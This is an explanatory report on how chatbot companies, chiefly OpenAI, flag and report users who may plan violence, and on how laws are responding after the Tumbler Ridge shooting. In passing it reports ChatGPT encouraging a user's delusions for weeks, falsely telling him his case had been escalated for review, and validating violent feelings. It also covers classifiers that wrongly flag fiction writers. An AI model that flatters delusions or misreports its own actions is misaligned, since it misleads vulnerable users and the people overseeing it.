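This classifier labels 99.9 percent of users correctly, but almost all the users it flags are harmless. Catching the one planner it missed would barely change that. The result depends mainly on the false positive rate, the share of harmless users it flags as dangerous, because there are so many harmless users.

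A system that scores each message separately can do even worse. If each harmless message had a 0.1 percent chance of a false flag, and the errors were independent, someone who sent 1,000 harmless messages would have a 63 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Whether a 1 percent chance justifies a report depends on what the police do with the report. A 1 percent chance is a poor reason to send armed officers to someone's home. But the imaginary company makes about 107 reports for each real planner, and many people would accept 107 quick checks of police records to prevent one mass shooting.

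OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026), so its real filter is probably much narrower than the one in the example.

### Looking at months of behaviour

Fazl Barez, a senior researcher on AI safety and governance at the University of Oxford, doubts that current AI models can "reliably" tell a hypothetical conversation from one that is likely to lead to harm. He said so in an Al Jazeera article that the Grenada Chronicle republished as *The chatbot murder guide* (2026). If the threshold for a flag is too low, the system will flag a novelist exploring how a murder would unfold, or a graduate student who needs to know how a pathogen could cause harm.

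A single message is often not enough to tell a novelist from an attacker. Barez said that identifying a credible threat may require looking at a user's interactions over several sessions. Kitson overstated this by summarising it as the only way. Someone who names a victim, a place and a date in one conversation can already be a credible threat.

A longer record of behaviour could make the reports more accurate. In a second version of the hypothetical example, the classifier waits for several months of behaviour, and its false-positive rate falls from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent. It also misses more planners, catching 80 of the 100, because some use the chatbot only briefly. It would flag about 10,000 harmless people as well. After the same human review, 76 planners and 100 harmless people would remain, so about 43 percent of the reports would be right. However, 24 planners would be missed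 instead of six.

That improvement depends on the extra months adding new information. Someone writing a crime novel will ask about murder in March, April and May, and a program that only counts violent messages will flag the writer three times. A change such as moving from inventing stories to asking practical questions about a real place would be more informative.

The harmless people left after a stricter search would be those who look most like attackers, so reviewers would probably make more mistakes about them. If reviewers wrongly reported 10 percent of them instead of 1 percent, only about 7 percent of the reports would be right.

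A long record can contain signs that a single exchange does not. For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. But Brooks was delusional rather than violent, and Adler already knew that the conversations had gone badly wrong. His analysis does not show how many ordinary long conversations the same tools would flag.

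Mother Jones found that Van Rootselaar had also discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months, as Harrison Dupré reported. Because she changed accounts, the record of those conversations is split between two accounts.

Spotting a change in one person's behaviour over time intrudes on other users' privacy, because the company has to keep and analyse months of private conversations, nearly all of them from people who are not planning violence.

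### How threat assessors judge a person

Behavioural threat assessment avoids much of the base-rate problem because it usually starts with a person who has already worried somebody. Psychologists, police officers and school staff then gather information about that person and assess whether they are moving towards violence. They do not rely on a profile of a typical attacker because it would fit far too many people.

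Threat assessors look for a grievance, such as a humiliation or rejection that the person cannot let go of. They also look for signs of planning, such as choosing a target, studying past attacks or visiting a site. Access to weapons matters because it makes a plan possible. Assessors watch closely for changes over time, such as when someone stops seeing friends, gives away belongings or begins to treat violence as the only way out. Stable relationships and hopes for the future suggest a lower risk.

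An FBI study published in 2018 examined 63 people who had carried out public shootings in the United States. It found that 77 percent had spent a week or longer planning, and that they had shown an average of four or five worrying behaviours that other people noticed. The study had no comparison group of people who behaved in similar ways and never attacked anyone. Its findings can help an assessor decide what to ask about a person, but a company cannot use them to estimate how many of its users with those signs are dangerous.

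A recent referral shows what a strong case looks like. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site, described a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who repeatedly told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He recorded her hobbies and the places she often went, described waiting for her in the car park of a sports facility, and claimed to have bought several guns. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and told the FBI, which passed the information to investigators in Florida. The man later pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation.

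His chats showed a grievance, a named target and a detailed plan. Whether he had weapons is less certain, because his lawyer said he owned no guns. A chat log can't confirm that a user who claims to have a rifle actually has one.

Chats can still give threat assessors evidence they rarely get, because a user may privately explain a grievance to a chatbot at length and from day to day. Most evidence in this field comes from remarks a friend happened to hear or a post a stranger happened to see. Mother Jones, citing court documents, reported that a man in Pittsburgh who pleaded guilty in March to stalking and violently threatening 11 women had used ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" to justify his thinking.

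A company usually cannot see the rest of a user's life. Van Rootselaar's posts elsewhere online covered mental illness, drugs, weapons and violence, according to a New York Times investigation that Lior cites. A reviewer at OpenAI could not ask her family or former teachers whether she had changed.

GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that a chatbot can shape a user's grievance and intent even when no extremist is directing the process. Investigators who look for contact with a violent group would find nothing in such a case. The attacks GNET examines include Tumbler Ridge, the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs and a knife attack in the Israeli town of Tira. These attacks had different targets and methods, so a search for one ideology would be unlikely to catch them all.

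Assessors need training to weigh such evidence. Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, who studies how algorithms affect high-stakes decisions, told Simon Fraser University (2026) that OpenAI had made "a clinical-style risk assessment it was never equipped to make". He may be right, although the plaintiffs describe the reviewers as trained professionals. Poorly trained reviewers could miss real threats or report people who pose no danger.

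### When staff have already singled someone out

OpenAI had already picked Van Rootselaar out from hundreds of millions of users when its employees discussed her in June 2025. Her case should therefore be compared with those of other users who had alarmed reviewers as much. Nobody outside the company knows how many such users there were, or how many later hurt anyone.

Police can check a company's report against their own records to better judge whether the person is a threat. Suppose, again hypothetically, that one in 100 of the people a company reports is planning an attack. Officers look up one of those people and find earlier gun seizures and mental-health calls. If that history is 20 times as common among the planners as among the other people reported, the chance that this person is planning an attack rises from 1 percent to about 17 percent. The company could not have made that calculation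 because it doesn't have the police records, and the police need the report to make it.

A company can pass on a concern without claiming that the user will attack, which weakens the argument that OpenAI should wait until it is nearly certain. But any rule OpenAI applied to Van Rootselaar would also have to apply to everyone whose chats looked equally worrying, including people who were never going to act on what they wrote.

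Looking up a known person is even easier. *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (The Star, 2026) reports that after the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas, an OpenAI investigator checked whether the driver had used ChatGPT. The investigator had a name from the police and did not have to predict anything. Recognising a banned user who opens a second account is similar, because it means matching names, devices or payment details rather than judging intent. The rarity of attackers is therefore a poor excuse for missing Van Rootselaar's second account.

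### What researchers have measured

Researchers have mostly tested whether AI models can label what a conversation contains, which is easier than predicting who will attack. Chat logs are available for too few known attackers to test predictions properly. And if police stop someone, nobody can be sure the prediction was right, because the person might not have gone through with the attack.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a model can recognise violent thoughts. It compared a language model's labels with the majority view of human readers. On 20 test items, the model found all eight in which most readers saw a user expressing violent thoughts, and wrongly flagged two of the other 12.

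That result is promising, but the sample is tiny. A model that misses three in ten such messages would still have about a 6 percent chance of catching all eight (0.7⁸). A false-positive rate of two in 12, or about 17 percent, would also overwhelm any team reviewing a popular chatbot's messages. The same model did much worse at recognising when a chatbot had validated a user's violent feelings, and seven of its ten flags for this were wrong.

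Fiction can also cause false alarms. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models on real conversations with Replika, an AI companion app. Human labellers had judged 465 of the conversations safe, but the worst model wrongly called 417 of them harmful. Some models applied the label "physical aggression" to a harmless conversation in which a user and Replika acted out a scene of a man dragging the user away. This resembles Barez's example of the novelist, except that here the chatbot was helping to write the story.

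The models also missed harmful conversations. For 16 of the 20, more than a fifth of the conversations they labelled harmless belonged in a harmful category. The models performed worst when the intent was implied or the context was ambiguous, which is a serious weakness when looking for attackers who hide their plans.

Two systems with the same overall score can flag very different numbers of innocent people. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested whether models could find employees misusing their access in invented company records. Two models both scored 0.80 on a common measure that combines the share of real cases found with the share of accusations that are right. One had a false-positive rate of 2.1 percent on ordinary activity and singled out three people in total, while the other had a rate of 81.3 percent and singled out 41. A court or regulator assessing OpenAI's system should therefore ask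 how often it misses real threats, how often it flags harmless activity, and how many people it flags.

A second automated check can remove many flags before a person reads them. The system in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) uses a classifier that needs little computing power to pick out suspicious chatbot replies, then a language model to check them. In one comparison, it flagged 14.9 percent of replies, against 37.8 percent for a simple classifier alone. It also used the language model about 97 percent less than a system that used one to check every reply. But the second check could also discard real cases. The researchers had people review replies that the system had flagged, which can show how many flags were right but not how many real cases the system missed. The reviewers were also rating the chatbot's behaviour, not the danger posed by its users.

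Missed cases are the hardest error to measure. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) studied 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and had clinicians read a random sample of 600 for risks that the automated system had missed. If such a sample contains no missed cases, statisticians can use the "rule of three" to estimate the highest rate at which they might still occur. That rate is about three divided by the sample size, or 0.5 percent for 600 conversations.

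That may be good enough for a fairly common problem. It would be useless for the imaginary chatbot with 100 planners among a billion users. The classifier could miss all 100, and a random sample of 600 users would almost certainly contain none of them. Reviewers would have to read about 30 million accounts without finding a missed planner to show that fewer than one user in ten million was a missed planner.

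Other researchers have tested chatbots with staged conversations. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots this way and praised Anthropic's Claude. The center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told the Taipei Times (2026) that Claude could "recognize escalating risk and discourage harm", and concluded that the technology to prevent this harm exists. His conclusion is reasonable for a chatbot's replies, but the test doesn't show that a company can identify users to report, because a chatbot that treated everyone as a threat would get a perfect score when every conversation is dangerous.

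Newer models will probably be better at telling role-play from a threat, but they still cannot detect a decision that a user has not made yet or never types.

### The costs of error

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police over conversations that allegedly threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The user had claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and suggested that he had Amodei "in his sights", according to the Grenada Chronicle. He later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and police neither charged nor detained him. Anthropic's decision seems reasonable, since a threat that names a weapon and a victim deserves a check. But if he was joking, Anthropic reported him to the police over a joke he made to a chatbot.

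Other people could suffer more, because a police visit can turn violent. In 2020 an officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellness check. Such deaths are rare, but a company that sends thousands of mistaken reports has to consider even a small risk.

Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Chinmayi Sharma's warning about minority groups is based on biases in the data used to train monitoring tools, Kitson reported. A 2019 study found that hate-speech detectors, a related kind of software, were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in African American English. A threat detector that misreads slang or song lyrics could make similar mistakes.

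Human review might not correct bias in the software's flags, because reviewers may share the same assumptions or see more cases from the group the software flags more often. When nearly all flags are false, as in the hypothetical example, nearly all the people affected by such a bias would be harmless. A company could check for bias by comparing false-positive rates between dialects and languages, but it would first need to collect reliable data on those groups.

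Monitoring could also put people off seeking help. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of hurting someone they love. The thoughts horrify them, and they may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a doctor. If they expect to be reported to the police, they may tell nobody. There is no good estimate of how many people would stop confiding in chatbots, and a company would struggle to produce one because its records don't show what users chose not to say.

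People who really are planning violence may also leave, for a chatbot that runs on their own computer, where no company can read the messages. A company that monitors heavily might then lose sight of the most careful planners while still reading the conversations of people who only wanted to talk.

A company can reduce these harms by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* describes a New York University report that would reserve referrals for credible, specific and imminent threats that a person has reviewed. The report suggests 988, the American suicide and crisis line, as a possible source of support for some users in crisis. This approach would spare many people a police visit, but requiring a specific and imminent threat could miss another user like Van Rootselaar.

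Users could also judge the risk better if companies told them when someone may read their chats and when the police may receive them. They cannot rely on the chatbot to explain this accurately. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened to him, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation for OpenAI to review and that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag. Adler describes these as false promises.

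## What has OpenAI changed since the shooting?

OpenAI now reports far more ChatGPT users to the police than it did before the Tumbler Ridge attack. It made over 200 referrals from July to September 2026, compared with a reported 15 to 30 a year in the past. ChatGPT can now also take a user's earlier conversations into account when someone may be in danger, and in October OpenAI announced tighter limits on what the chatbot tells people about weapons and past attacks. OpenAI has published little evidence of how well these changes work, and outsiders cannot yet check several of its promises to Canada.

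### The promises to Canada

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, four days after the first press report about the banned account. Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, said they left disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. O'Leary sent her letter two days after the meeting.

The most important change in the letter, a looser referral threshold, was already in place, but most of the others were still to come. O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police so that referrals would reach them quickly. This could save time in an emergency, but only once OpenAI has decided to make a referral, which it chose not to do in June 2025.

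She also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, giving priority to the most dangerous, and to reassess periodically how readily the automated systems flag possible violence. The second promise matters because employees see only the conversations those systems flag, so a looser rule for calling the police has no effect on the rest.

Altman made further commitments in early March, when he met Solomon and Premier Eby within two days. *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) lists commitments to report threats directly to the RCMP, review accounts flagged in the past, redirect users in distress, and give Canadian experts access to the company's safety office. According to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026), Solomon said that Canadian specialists in privacy,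 mental health and policing would help review high-risk cases involving Canadians, and that OpenAI would report on its new procedures. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Engadget published the story.

Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon wanted the review to cover every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year. This would have covered accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria, but it would have been a big job. If the classifiers flagged only one message in a million, they would flag about 900,000 messages worldwide in a year. OpenAI does not appear to have published any results from such a review.

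Bélisle-Pipon objects that Altman was offering internal changes as a substitute for government oversight. A company can drop a voluntary promise, and the public may never find out.

### The new referral threshold

OpenAI published its revised rule on 28 April, the day before seven families sued. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The old threshold, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", also required the risk to be both credible and imminent.

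The main difference is that reviewers applying the rule no longer need the user to have mentioned a target, a weapon or a date. The wording is also firmer. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer such cases, and in April it wrote that it does. The April version also omits the words "serious physical", although that could just be a looser summary of the same internal rule.

OpenAI says it would now refer the account it banned in June 2025, even though the attack came eight months later. The company must therefore use "imminent" more broadly than ordinary English does. The phrase "potential risk of imminent violence" in O'Leary's letter suggests this, since it sets a lower bar than evidence that violence is about to happen.

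The April post also gives more detail on what happens after the software flags a conversation. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, take action if the user broke a rule, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk using "structured criteria". Fixed criteria should make decisions more consistent, which would help in a case like Van Rootselaar's, where employees disagreed. But OpenAI has not published them, so outsiders can't tell how it would rate a particular set of messages.

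OpenAI still tells no one but the user about most bans for violence. The company says that when it bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It gave no figures for how often this works, and it did not address the customer service message that, according to the plaintiffs, told banned users how to return.

OpenAI also announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company could notify if the user seemed to need support. This is a gentler option than calling the police and could help someone in despair who wants a friend to know, but someone hiding a plan to kill people is unlikely to sign up for it.

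### Carrying warnings from one conversation to the next

In May, OpenAI described a partial fix for one of the weaknesses it had admitted the previous August, that ChatGPT could miss a danger spread over several chats. The fix, called "safety summaries" in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), uses a model trained for safety reasoning to write short, factual notes about earlier messages that suggest a serious risk. ChatGPT can then use a note in a later conversation to refuse a request, leave out details or steer the user towards help. The company keeps the notes for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

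OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. It reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The 52 percent figure is the most relevant to Tumbler Ridge, but OpenAI did not give the success rates behind it. The rate could have risen from 20 percent to about 30 percent, or from 60 percent to about 91 percent. Because no success rate can exceed 100 percent, the old one was at most about 66 percent (100 ÷ 1.52), or 48 percent if OpenAI meant percentage points. ChatGPT therefore failed at least a third of these tests before the update. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably much lower.

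The notes are sometimes inaccurate. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to treat a novelist as a threat, and the novelist might never learn why. However, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes in everyday chats, which suggests that the system rarely interferes with them.

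The notes probably would not have made much difference to Van Rootselaar after the ban, because she had opened a new account and OpenAI did not claim that the notes follow a person to one. But new notes could have built up on the second account, where she reportedly discussed guns, explosives and suicide. The May post also discusses only ChatGPT's replies and does not describe the notes as a way to alert the employees who decide on referrals.

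### ChatGPT for Teens

Since the summer, OpenAI has put much of its effort into younger users. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, which the company published in July 2026, compares keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood to telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet, and argues for access with special protections instead. The same month, OpenAI began alerting parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

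On 18 August, OpenAI began a worldwide rollout of ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). It needs no download and starts automatically for users known or suspected to be teenagers, Torney and Radesky explain in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. Writing for Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, they supported the idea of a separate experience for minors but asked for evidence that the safeguards worked.

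Common Sense Media then tested ChatGPT for Teens itself and rated it an "unacceptable risk" after it failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported in October that promised guardrails were not working as described. These tests came before OpenAI announced its latest limits on violence and weapons, so they are not evidence about those limits, but they are a good reason not to assume that a safeguard works because the company has announced it.

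### The October announcement

OpenAI's most detailed changes on violence came on 30 October, almost nine months after the attack. The company has decided to tell all users less about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, even when the information is easy to find elsewhere. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack, including the weapons used and how the attacker got them, or compare in detail the harm done by different attacks. Users can still ask how an attack affected its victims or how to recognise warning signs.

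These limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so on this narrow subject OpenAI no longer tries to tell novelists from attackers. That should make it much harder to get an answer by calling a question fictional, as Van Rootselaar reportedly did with her question about shotguns. Writers, students and historians will have to look elsewhere. That seems a reasonable trade, since they can use a library, and studying past attackers is one of the signs of planning that threat assessors look for.

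ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI has not defined those signs, and it admits it is still working on "how to recognize warning signs reliably", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

If the age-prediction system predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems that someone could misuse, even if the user has shown no sign of violent intent. The prediction relies on signals such as behaviour. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through an outside company, but teenagers whom it mistakes for adults have little reason to correct the error. OpenAI has not published an error rate. Van Rootselaar was 18 at the time of the attack, so even a perfectly accurate system would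 not have applied these limits to her by then.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Ending the chat would interrupt the hours of encouragement that the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs complain about. But once the chat is closed, ChatGPT can't encourage an ambivalent teenager to get help, which the expert who reviewed Follman's test wanted it to do.

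### What was in force by December?

OpenAI wrote on 30 October that the new safeguards would begin to roll out "in the next few weeks" and gave no date for any of them. Some have probably started since then, but the company does not appear to have confirmed which.

| Change | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Looser referral criteria | In force since before 26 February |
| Safety notes carried between chats | In use since May |
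| Alerts to parents when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence | In force since July |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Rolling out since 18 August |
| Less detail about past attacks | Announced; start not confirmed |
| More cautious answers after warning signs | Announced; start not confirmed |
| Less weapons information for teenagers | Announced; start not confirmed |
| Automatic ending of chats and pausing of accounts | Announced; start not confirmed |
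| Alerts to parents about paused accounts | Still in development in October |
| Community Safety Report | Due in early 2027 |

### What do 200 referrals mean?

If OpenAI kept up its third-quarter pace for a year, it would make more than 800 referrals, at least 27 times the highest earlier estimate, which was 30. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, so user growth alone can't explain the increase. OpenAI must be finding more cases, reporting a larger share of those it finds, or both. The comparison is rough because the earlier estimate did not come from a published company report and the two figures may count different things.

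Referrals remain very rare. OpenAI has more than 800 million users, so 200 referrals in a quarter is about one for every four million. That is far from the mass reporting of private conversations that critics fear, though referrals would no longer be so rare after another increase on the same scale.

OpenAI claims that the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but the number of referrals isn't enough to show this. As Rijo pointed out, the company did not say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in any earlier quarter. It also did not say how many were false alarms. Without these details, readers can't tell whether, say, 200 reports stopped 50 attacks or sent police to the homes of 200 harmless people. OpenAI may not know the outcome of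 every case, since police don't have to tell it, but it could publish the outcomes it knows.

The company linked to news stories about two cases, one about cyberstalking in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Police held him for 54 days, and he was free by 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He must have been in custody by about 20 June, so his case can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter.

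His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the disclosure was flawed, because a violent message can look different if the chatbot suggested the idea or had agreed to write a story. The replies may also reveal failures by OpenAI, which gives the company an interest in leaving them out.

OpenAI already publishes better figures on government requests for users' data. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. OpenAI makes referrals on its own initiative rather than at the authorities' request, but it could publish a similar table for them,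 with the number it made, the countries involved and the results it knows about.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and a new one every six months. It has promised anonymised examples, an explanation of how it detects and investigates violence, and "relevant data". The report would be the obvious place for referrals by country, the number of accounts OpenAI bans and its error rates, but the company has not committed to publishing them. The number of users it banned for violence but did not report to the police would be especially useful, because Van Rootselaar was one of them.

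### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

In early September, the Government of British Columbia said that commitments by Altman and O'Leary "have yet to be matched by meaningful action for the people most affected". The province repeated the accusation when it sued later that month. In its headline material, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) goes further and claims to reveal that promised reforms "were never delivered".

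That is too sweeping, because by the time the province sued, OpenAI had published its new referral rule, introduced the safety notes and launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The rise in referrals also suggests that the new rule changed what employees do. But the province's September statement was about the people of Tumbler Ridge, and none of these changes compensates a family or pays for a school.

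The province has a stronger case on the promises that were specific to Canada. There is no public account of what the review of old flags found, which Canadian experts have helped to assess cases, or how many referrals have gone to the RCMP. OpenAI may have kept these promises privately, and if so, it could weaken the province's argument considerably by producing the records in court. The October changes help OpenAI's defence less, because it announced them more than five weeks after the province sued.

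### What do other companies promise?

Anthropic, Google and Meta also reserve the right to report users, but their public rules are less specific than OpenAI's. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose personal data when it considered this necessary to protect someone's health and safety. Google told users that it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm, and listed school shootings among its examples. Meta said in its rules on violent content that it would work with the police when it believed there was a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety.

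None of these passages requires the danger to be imminent, so on paper all three companies could report someone like Van Rootselaar more easily than OpenAI could in June 2025. But Anthropic's and Google's wording permits a report without requiring one, and Meta's lets the company decide what counts as genuine. Google and Meta also wrote their rules for a wide range of services, such as email and social media, rather than for long private conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI's April post is more useful to an outsider because it describes the steps from an automated flag to a referral.

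*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, criticises the lack of government oversight of such policies. Each company decides what to look for, how certain it must be and whether to tell anyone. The companies' conduct is therefore more informative than the wording of their policies. However, the public knows of only a few cases, such as Anthropic's report of the user who allegedly threatened its chief executive and Google's alleged failure to restrict Jonathan Gavalas's flagged account.

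## What have governments done, and should reporting be required by law?

No Canadian statute specifically requires an AI company to tell the police that a user may be planning violence. Since the Tumbler Ridge attack, federal ministers have questioned OpenAI, British Columbia has ordered an inquest, and the federal government has introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate chatbots. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee on 5 December 2026. A law requiring companies to report serious threats their staff had already found would be defensible, but one requiring them to search everyone's conversations would be much harder to justify.

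### Ottawa's meeting with OpenAI

Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, called OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa after what he called "disturbing reports" that the company had not promptly passed on warning signs. After the meeting on 24 February, he said the company's leaders had brought no "substantial new safety measures" but would return with proposals, according to paNOW's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). The ministers of justice, public safety and culture also took part.

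The ministers had little legal power to demand more. Two federal bills, one on AI and one on online harms, had died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. The ministers therefore got promises, including one to provide direct contacts for Canadian police, which O'Leary wrote that they had requested. She also offered to help the government bring the industry together to develop "best practices" for referrals, which companies could ignore without breaking any law.

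On the day of the meeting, researchers sent ministers a brief, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026). The brief urged them to include chatbots in a new version of the failed online harms bill. The old bill was mainly about social media, where other users can see a threatening post and report it. The Tyee (2026) pointed out that month that chatbot conversations are private, so usually only the company can notice a threat.

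### The inquest and the privacy investigation

In March, British Columbia ordered a coroner's inquest into the deaths. At an inquest, a coroner and a jury hear evidence in public about who died and how, when and where. The jury can recommend ways to prevent similar deaths, but it cannot find anyone legally responsible, and nobody has to follow its recommendations.

An inquest can examine the police, the health system and the school without first deciding whether OpenAI owes anyone money. But a British Columbia coroner cannot compel witnesses in California to attend. Unless OpenAI cooperates, the inquest may reveal more about the guns that police seized and returned than about the debate inside the company.

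The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating, but OpenAI is challenging the commissioner's order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press. Privacy law mostly limits what companies may disclose, so even a finding against OpenAI would not by itself create a duty to report dangerous users.

### Bill C-34

The federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. Its best-known measure would make social media platforms block children under 16, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media* (2026). The bill would also create a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission, according to its full title in Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). Some coverage calls it the Safe Social Media Act.

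The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", take measures to reduce harmful replies, and have crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). A crisis protocol could range from showing a user a helpline number to calling the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out. For a case like Tumbler Ridge, the most important detail is whether a company must ever contact the police, and on what evidence.

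British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the legislation could not come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). After Mother Jones published its first quotations from the chats in September, she asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Only the federal Parliament can make criminal law in Canada.

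A few days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the fall. *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026) noted that he might have meant either Bill C-34 or a separate bill.

Experts who testified in November urged members of Parliament to pass the bill, including a pediatrician worried about both social media and chatbots, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). Around the end of the month, Marc Miller, the culture minister, defended it before the House of Commons heritage committee. He cited Tumbler Ridge as an example of people "taking it out on others" because of online hate, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Tumbler Ridge is an awkward example for a bill on social media because the lawsuits are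 about private conversations with a chatbot, so the bill's chatbot rules are the part that might have mattered.

The committee can still amend the bill. After that, it would need to pass the House and the Senate before becoming law.

### The United States

On 3 December, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a coalition of state and local prosecutors, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that the prosecutors asked for stronger safeguards against people using chatbots to plan shootings. The letters put pressure on the companies but impose no new legal duty.

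California passed two related laws in 2025. One requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, these companies must also tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without naming them. The other law requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents", such as losing control of a model. A customer describing a shooting would not normally count as one.

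Congress has considered a broader reporting duty before. In 2020, senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn introduced the See Something, Say Something Online Act. It would have required online services to send the Justice Department reports of suspicious posts and messages related to violent crime, terrorism or serious drug offences. A company that failed to report them could have lost its protection under Section 230. Neither that bill nor a 2021 version passed.

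Advocates are now pressing for a wider duty of care. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that chatbot companies should have legal duties instead of voluntary commitments. A duty of care could improve a chatbot's replies without requiring the company to call the police, so a legislature that wants such calls would have to require them explicitly.

### Who should decide?

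Governments could let companies decide which cases to refer, set a legal threshold for referral, or have worrying cases go to an independent body. The details of the last two would depend on how the law was written, so the table shows one plausible version of each.

| | Company discretion | Legal duty | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to alert police | The company | The company, under a threshold set by law | Trained assessors outside the company |
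| What triggers a report | The company's own rule | A reviewer reasonably believes a user may seriously hurt someone | A lower level of concern, because the assessors see the case before the police do |
| What users are told | Whatever the company publishes | The threshold, and that a report was made once it is safe to tell them | The rules, and the outcome once it is safe to tell them |
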